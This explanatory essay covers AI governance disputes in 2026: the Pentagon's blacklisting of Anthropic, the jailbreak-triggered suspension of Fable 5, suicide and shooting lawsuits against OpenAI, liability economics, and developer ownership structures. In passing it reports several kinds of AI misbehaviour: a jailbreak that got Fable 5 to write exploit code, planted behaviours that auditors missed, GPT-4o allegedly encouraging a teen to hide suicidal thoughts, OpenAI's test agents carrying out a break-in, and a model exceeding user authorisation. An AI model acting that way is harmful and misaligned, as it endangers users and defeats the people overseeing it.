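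The judges also drew opposite conclusions about motive from the continued negotiations between the two sides. Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have pursued a contract the day after the designation. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his views on AI safety, and concluded that it was reacting to the contract dispute rather than his opinions. Motive is a good example of an unverifiable fact, because the officials know why they acted but outsiders can only infer it.

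For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

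### Who should set limits on military use

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and that deciding what the military may do is Congress's job. If one supplier can add its own restrictions, others can too, perhaps with worse values. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Katsas raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, in a passage quoted in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s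 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic can answer that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders to the army, and Hegseth had said that he had many other suppliers. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a general does not, and limiting the model's use is one way to act on that knowledge. On surveillance, the government has a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to act for the people it would be watching, and they would have little chance of finding out.

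The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for something unrelated to the military. The government needed a real threat of sabotage to justify that ban, and its account of the threat changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems, or see what the military asks it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive already poisoned.

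This fear has some basis, because auditors in the games described earlier often missed planted behaviours, and the Pentagon's own testers might too. But they might miss them in any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin attributed mainly to the company's criticism.

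Michael still defends the designation. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the undisputed facts in Lin's case show narrower restrictions, since Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two of them.

### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

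The order's legal basis was export control, the government's power to require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad or to foreigners in the United States. The Commerce Department administers export controls and has long applied them to goods such as advanced chips. According to Mondaq, the order was their first known use on a particular frontier model. The order restricted foreigners' access to the models, but it led to Americans losing access as well.

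Officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The order gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic published four:

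- It will give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing.
- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

The government had a serious case for acting fast. Anthropic described the model underneath Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and outsiders got past part of them within three days of release. Nobody could be sure at first how much further the method would go, and a suspension is easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. If the 19-day suspension cost users and Anthropic $500 million, and a disaster would have cost $50 billion, the suspension was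 worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

Anthropic replied that the pause barely reduced the risk. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, hardly any developer could release one. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. It says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the government has told the public much less about the evidence than Anthropic has.

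Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, as Amodei had proposed two days earlier, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Officials issued the June order without public evidence or a hearing. The company's objection to this is persuasive even if the officials were right to worry, because without published reasons outsiders could not tell whether the intervention was careful, careless or vindictive.

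### One agent with several principals

A developer answers to a government, customers, shareholders and the wider public, and they often want different things. Economists call this common agency. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston gave it its standard treatment in two papers of 1986, *Common Agency* and *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*. In *Menu Auctions*, each principal announces what it will pay the agent for every action the agent might take. If an action *a* is worth u(a) to the agent itself, and principal number *i* offers tᵢ(a) for it, the agent chooses the action that maximises

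u(a) + t₁(a) + t₂(a) + … + tₙ(a).

Bernheim and Whinston focused on equilibria in which each principal's offers reflect its true gains. The agent then chooses the action that is best for itself and the principals making offers combined, without regard for anyone who can't make an offer. *Common Agency* treats the harder case of hidden action, in which even principals who can pay generally get a different result from the one they would have chosen together.

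A threat enters the calculation as a negative payment. Suppose the military gains $3 billion if a developer lifts a limit, and can cost the developer $3 billion if it refuses. Keeping the limit is worth $5 billion to the public, but the public can put financial pressure on the developer only through customers who would leave if the limit were lifted, and their business is worth $1 billion. A developer that thinks only of money will lift the limit, losing $1 billion instead of $3 billion, even though the public loses $2 billion more than the military gains. It will keep the limit only if it values its principles at more than $2 billion.

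The rankings below are inferences from what each party did or stood to gain.

| | Military limits, best outcome to worst | Fable 5, best outcome to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No limits; blacklisting; a plain end to the contract; limits kept | Suspension, then a stronger filter; indefinite suspension; on sale throughout |
| Anthropic | Limits kept; a plain end to the contract; blacklisting; no limits | On sale throughout; suspension, then a stronger filter; indefinite suspension |
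| Customers | Military contractors had most to fear from blacklisting; others had little at stake | Same as Anthropic |
| Shareholders, if they cared only about money | A contract on either terms; a plain end to it; blacklisting | Same as Anthropic |
| Wider public | Unknown, and probably divided | Depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was |

In the Pentagon dispute, the two sides could have parted quietly. Anthropic preferred this, but the government preferred to blacklist the company, probably because a blacklisting also warns other suppliers. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported that the company has told the D.C. Circuit that the court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

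By this ranking, a company run only to make money for its shareholders would have given in. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It refused before it could know that a judge would block most of them, which suggests its leaders meant what they said. They may also have expected a reputation for caution to attract customers and staff. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, though this doesn't show that the refusal caused the rise.

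Anthropic also had other principals, some of them inside the government. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House held friendly talks with Amodei about Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic offered national security agencies substantial free help with Mythos. An agent with a valuable product can gain leverage over one principal by dealing with another, whether or not it intends to.

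In June the government could impose a much larger penalty, and Anthropic moved towards the government's position. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It obeyed the formal order the same day. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would have worried about a government that could turn off its models at will. The new filter blocked something Anthropic regarded as routine defensive work, and it wrongly interrupts ordinary programming more often. Customers therefore bore part of the burden of satisfying the government.

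### Whether a government speaks for the public

An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a company does. But it can be wrong about what the public wants, and voters did not choose Trump or Hegseth for their views on the terms of an AI contract. The groups that supported Anthropic in court were impressively varied, but they weren't elected either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired senior officers, investors, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google among them.

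The government also consists of several agents of the public, each meant to check the others. Under the statute in Lin's case, the defence secretary could exclude a supplier only if he told congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation. He was asking Congress and voters to trust his decision while withholding the information they needed to judge it, and the public has the same complaint about developers. An official who gives reasons, follows the procedure and accepts review has a stronger claim to act for the public than one who uses social media to announce a ban.

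Even a careful American government would represent only part of the public. Anthropic said that its recalled model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Many of them live abroad and can't vote in American elections, yet the order specifically targeted foreigners. Most of the people autonomous weapons might kill by mistake would also be foreigners. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. They left out the interests of people who might come under surveillance.

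Anthropic's refusal gave people some protection from the surveillance it feared, but it covered only one supplier. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. A law against such surveillance would have bound every supplier and the Pentagon as well.

### What an order to the maker can reach

The two disputes also show that control over a model depends heavily on where it runs. The Pentagon had Claude on systems that Anthropic could not access, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Ordinary users of Fable 5 had no such copy, so a single government order to Anthropic cut off their access that same evening, although they had done nothing wrong and Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

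An order to the developer would not have worked if the weights had been published, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Those users would have kept access whether the order was mistaken or justified.

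## Lawsuits against AI developers for harm

An injured person or a bereaved family can sue an AI developer without any official's help. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, whereas a government order can stop a model before it hurts anyone if officials act in time. By late 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of such lawsuits. The best known is over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

### Raine v. OpenAI

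Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October, alleges that GPT-4o became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note.

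The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet the system never ended a conversation. It allegedly gave the last photograph he sent, hours before his death, a risk score of 0%. If this is accurate, OpenAI's computers held information about Raine that his parents lacked, though its employees may not have seen it.

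The parents make seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a maker must pay for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was. The parents allege that GPT-4o's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. Two more claims repeat these allegations under negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The other three are for unfair business practices, for wrongful death, and for the harm Raine himself could have sued over had he lived. In October, the parents amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

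According to the complaint, Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, which cut months of planned safety testing to one week. He allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. The parents also say OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on suicide. Under its 2022 guidelines, the model was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. Under new guidelines issued five days before the launch, it was supposed to let people talk, point them to help and not end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on where the model should take extra care.

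The change in the rules is less clear-cut than the complaint suggests. The 2022 guidelines, as the complaint quotes them, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which leaves out many conversations about suicidal feelings. A flat refusal could also leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The test scores are more damaging to OpenAI. In its tests, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations. People who confide in a chatbot have long conversations, so the perfect score was weak evidence of their safety.

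The lawyers took the claim about one week of testing from press reports and the scores from the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5. None of this came from OpenAI's confidential files.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around safety filters. Both sides could be right about much of this, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help and still give dangerous answers in between.

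In early 2026 a court grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces part of the lawyers' request. Families were still adding cases to the group in October. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a trial date, a ruling on the merits or a settlement in *Raine*.

### What developers allegedly knew in Florida and Canada

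Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had grown attached to a character on the company's chatbot app. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed similar technology at Google, where internal research had found it too dangerous to release. The allegation concerns knowledge of a general danger, not of the specific risk to her son. The judge let her main claims proceed in May 2025, and the two sides later settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

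Victims of a school shooting in Canada and their families have sued OpenAI over what it allegedly knew about the shooter. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for planning gun violence about eight months before the shooting. They say a safety team read the conversations and recommended telling the police, but company leaders vetoed this and only deactivated the account, after which she opened another.

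OpenAI accepts that it flagged and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and considered referring her to the police. It says her activity did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026). Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies the claim that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, took part in the original decision.

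Victims, families and witnesses had filed 37 suits in California by early September, and the province of British Columbia has also sued (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits there. In November it argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

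A therapist usually knows the patient and sees few enough people to judge each threat. A developer sees far more conversations, many of them fiction or dark jokes, and reporting every alarming one would expose many innocent people to police visits. This is a good argument against a duty to report every flagged conversation, but it is weaker if, as the families allege, trained staff had read the conversations and wanted to call the police.

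Such a duty could also discourage monitoring, as would punishing developers only for faults they know about. In both Raine and the Canadian cases, the flags from OpenAI's screening of users' messages are among the plaintiffs' best evidence. Courts can remove the incentive not to monitor by asking what a reasonably careful company would have noticed.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

With liability, the public can leave a developer unsupervised until something goes wrong, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test carefully even without inspections.

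If a suit survives early motions to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The Raines' complaint includes ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants, whose names the family hopes to learn as the case proceeds. The Canadian plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had to leave out most of what people at OpenAI had done, but a court could order the company to hand over that kind of evidence.

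Plaintiffs must first overcome several legal defences. Product liability applies to products, and The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, or that they are immune under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In June 2026 a California judge rejected similar arguments from Meta and YouTube and upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars to a young user who had claimed that the design of their apps harmed her, regardless of content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) treats the ruling as a preview of the AI cases, though Meta expects to overturn it on appeal.

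### Harms that courts miss

Courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of deaths in a vulnerable group from 1,000 to 1,300. It has caused 300 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one is 300 in 1,300, or 23%. If statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose. Chat records can help by showing what the chatbot wrote to a particular person. That is far more than most victims of pollution can show, but the records still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

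Some families never learn they have anything to sue over. The Raines found the conversations only by searching their son's devices after he died. A person who took a model's bad advice about a loan or a medicine may never connect the resulting harm to the model. In the careful-testing example, each undiscovered case lowers the probability that someone traces the harm to the developer.

Damages may also be far smaller than the harm. The Canadian families sued in California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Their lawyers say that British Columbia's law usually gives the relatives of a wrongfully killed child nothing.

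When a harm costs each of ten million people $5, none of them will hire a lawyer to recover the money. Class actions let many people sue together, and a state can sue on behalf of its residents. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states use the same lawyers and that long passages in their complaints are identical. Sharing the work makes it affordable for a small state to sue a very large company.

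Settlements can keep the most useful evidence private. A developer facing twelve similar cases might expect the documents from one trial to add $10 million to what it pays in each of the other eleven. Keeping those documents out of court would then save it $110 million, so it could offer the first family far more than their own case is worth. The family would be entitled to accept, and their lawyers have a duty to put the family's interests before the public's. But the public would not learn how the developer tested its model. Garcia's case against Character Technologies likewise settled before a trial could examine what the company knew.

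### Developers that cannot pay

Even if a victim wins, the developer may not have enough money to pay the damages. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm whose damages would exceed its assets.

In the careful-testing example, testing costs $40 million and cuts the chance of $2 billion in harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose victims can trace the harm to the developer half the time, and the developer can pay at most $1.5 billion. Careful testing then reduces the damages it can expect to pay by 0.04 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion, or $30 million. Because this is less than the $40 million cost, a developer that considers only money won't test carefully. A court award of $10 billion wouldn't change that, since the developer could still pay only $1.5 billion.

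The largest developers could pay $2 billion in damages, but a bad enough accident could cause more harm than even they could pay for. Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion reflects what investors hope it will earn, and if one of its models caused a catastrophe, much of that value would disappear before any victim's case reached court.

### Four proposed repairs

The table shows how much careful testing would save the $1.5 billion developer under different rules. The developer will test carefully only if it saves at least $40 million by doing so.

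| Rule | Saving from careful testing |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30 million |
| Negligence, if courts always recognise careless testing | $37.5 million |
| Strict liability, plus $125 million in punitive damages for each near miss | $40 million |
| Strict liability, plus $2 billion of insurance from an insurer that can judge the testing | $40 million |
| The same, from an insurer that can't judge it | Nothing |
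| Negligence, plus $2 billion of insurance from an insurer that can judge the testing | $50 million |
| Protection from lawsuits in exchange for a certificate that requires careful testing | $37.5 million |
| The same, if the certifier passes careless developers too | Nothing |

Under **strict liability**, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, which helps greatly when carelessness is a hidden action. They still have to prove causation, however, and Shavell showed that strict liability can give a weaker incentive to take care than negligence does when a company can't pay the full damages. A careful developer still pays for some accidents under strict liability but for none under negligence, so in the example, care saves it $37.5 million more under negligence (0.05 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion). But negligence gives the stronger incentive there only if victims can prove careless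 testing more than 80% of the time.

**Punitive damages for near misses** are the main proposal in law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts themselves, so Weil would have them charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose careless testing also raises the chance of a small break-in, which victims can always trace, from 2% to 10%. Punitive damages of $125 million per break-in would then make careful testing worth another $10 million to the developer (0.08 × $125 million). This closes the gap, and the developer can afford the damages.

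A jury would have to estimate how likely a small accident was to become a disaster of a kind that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such probabilities. American law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a break-in that did $5 million of damage might support only about $45 million in punitive damages. Large awards would also make developers less willing to admit near misses, unless courts greatly reduced the awards for developers that promptly reported their own accidents.

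**Compulsory insurance** makes more money available to victims. If the developer must insure against the full $2 billion, and the insurer can tell careful testing from careless, the premium should fall by about $40 million when the developer tests carefully. An insurer also has more reason to look closely than an evaluator the developer pays, because the insurer loses money if it misses a problem. But Shavell warned that insurers may be unable to observe care. They would then charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and developers would have no financial reason to test. Insurers also have few past AI accidents from which to estimate the risk of a very large one, and might refuse to cover it.

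Policy researcher Dean Ball proposes **certification in exchange for protection** in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. Those that meet a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits (private suits for harm) when customers misuse their models, but would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. Ball wants several certifiers to compete because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough, and he includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards. California's SB 813, described earlier, offers a similar exchange.

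If all the harm in the example came from misuse, the $1.5 billion developer would reject this offer, because it would have to spend $40 million on testing to get protection worth $37.5 million. A developer that could pay the full $2 billion would accept, because protection would be worth $50 million to it. Ball's exchange therefore works better alongside compulsory insurance, which makes protection more valuable to every developer.

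A lax certifier is the larger worry, because victims of misuse would lose both compensation and the chance to obtain documents, while the developer would have no more reason to be careful than before. People would also argue over what counts as misuse. The Hugging Face break-in clearly wasn't misuse, because OpenAI's own test agents carried it out. But OpenAI says Raine misused ChatGPT, while his parents say it worked as designed.

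### Whether liability holds back useful products

Courts hear from people a product hurt but seldom from those it helped. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents suing in that case argue that OpenAI should have blocked ChatGPT from giving advice on prescription drugs. That restriction might have saved their daughter, but it could harm people who have no doctor to ask. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most American manufacturers out of the market, although the vaccine saved far more people than it hurt.

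The usual reply is that if a product is worth more than the harm it does, its developer can pay for that harm and keep selling it. In the example, a developer that earns more than $60 million from the model would still release it if required to pay for both the testing and the remaining $20 million of expected harm. Without liability, strangers would bear that harm and, in effect, subsidize the developer.

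This reply is right only if the developer collects enough of the benefit. Suppose the model is worth $500 million to the public but earns $50 million, because most people use it free. Strict liability would then keep a very useful model off the market. A negligence rule would not, since a careful developer would pay only the $40 million for testing, but people harmed by the model would get nothing. Congress faced a similar problem with vaccines. In 1986 it set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar levy on AI could compensate people harmed by careful developers' models, while careless developers could still be sued.

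### Liability laws in 2026

American courts are applying mostly old laws to claims that AI caused harm. One useful exception is a California law, in effect since January 2026, that stops developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died of an overdose after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice on drugs. His parents rely on the California law in their suit against OpenAI, described in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), but they still have to prove that the advice caused his death.

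In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products or services by treating them as products and letting people sue under federal law. It has not passed. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. OpenAI endorsed that requirement in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audit reports could also help plaintiffs show what a developer knew before an accident.

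The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes developers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that the product was likely defective or likely caused the harm, a judge can presume that it did or was. The developer, which has the records, must then prove otherwise. The directive covers only products that go on sale after that deadline, so it would not have helped anyone GPT-4o harmed.

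## Ownership structures at OpenAI and Anthropic

Courts and regulators usually deal with a developer after it has made its decisions. Someone inside the company decides whether to release a model, and no contract or law can settle that decision in advance for a model nobody has built yet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that no contract can cover everything, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They defined ownership as holding these control rights.

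One of their examples is an insurance agent's list of clients. If the agent owns the list, she can take her clients to another insurer, so she has good reason to find people who will renew for years. If the insurer owns it, she can't, and she may care only about making the first sale. No contract can spell out how hard she should look for loyal clients, so her effort depends partly on who owns the list.

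The right to make a company's decisions usually goes with the right to its profits, because people make better decisions when they bear the losses from bad ones. This reasoning is incomplete for AI because much of the harm falls on people outside the company, as in the careful-testing example. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to separate the two rights by giving some control to people who are supposed to consider that harm as well.

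### OpenAI before and after November 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, which has no shareholders. It needed more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company in which investors could earn a limited return and employees shared in the profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control of the company, and neither the staff nor Microsoft, the largest investor, had a board vote.

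On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*). The board had the legal right to do this. But Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a mass departure.

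Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially.

These events are an imperfect test of whether a board can stop an unsafe release. The directors doubted Altman's honesty and were not objecting to a particular model. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were still describing that concern in court in 2026, as WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported. The directors also told the staff very little at the time, and a board with clear evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept more employees on its side. Still, the board lost without anyone outvoting it, because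 a company that depends on a few hundred skilled people and a great deal of outside money is worth little without them.

### The terms of the 2025 conversion

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap. In return it received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth $130 billion, and the right to more shares if their price rises enough. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

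The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan for about a year and accepted it on conditions, which The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* summarises. Safety and security must come before financial considerations in the company's decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information it receives.

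Under these terms, two elected officials can complain on the public's behalf if OpenAI breaks its commitments, which is an unusual protection. But the Foundation is a less independent principal than it may appear. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and when the new structure began, nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. If a delayed release cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity.

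The duty to balance interests is also hard for the public to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by a model has no such right. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its structure, acknowledges that PBC status permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it.

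Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI, tried to undo the conversion in court. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring reversed and $150 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed those claims. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust claim remained unresolved. Musk said he would appeal.

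The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk told the jury that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from knowing they have stolen it. As a competitor, he had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone who watches a charity from outside faces the same difficulty. A mission can change gradually, in documents that outsiders don't see, and the deadline to sue may pass before they can prove it.

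### The committee and the Preparedness team in 2026

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after it disbanded its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and Kolter became its chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has since joined the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

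There appears to be no public record of the committee itself delaying a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the Astra decision, and the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its risk decisions "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee.

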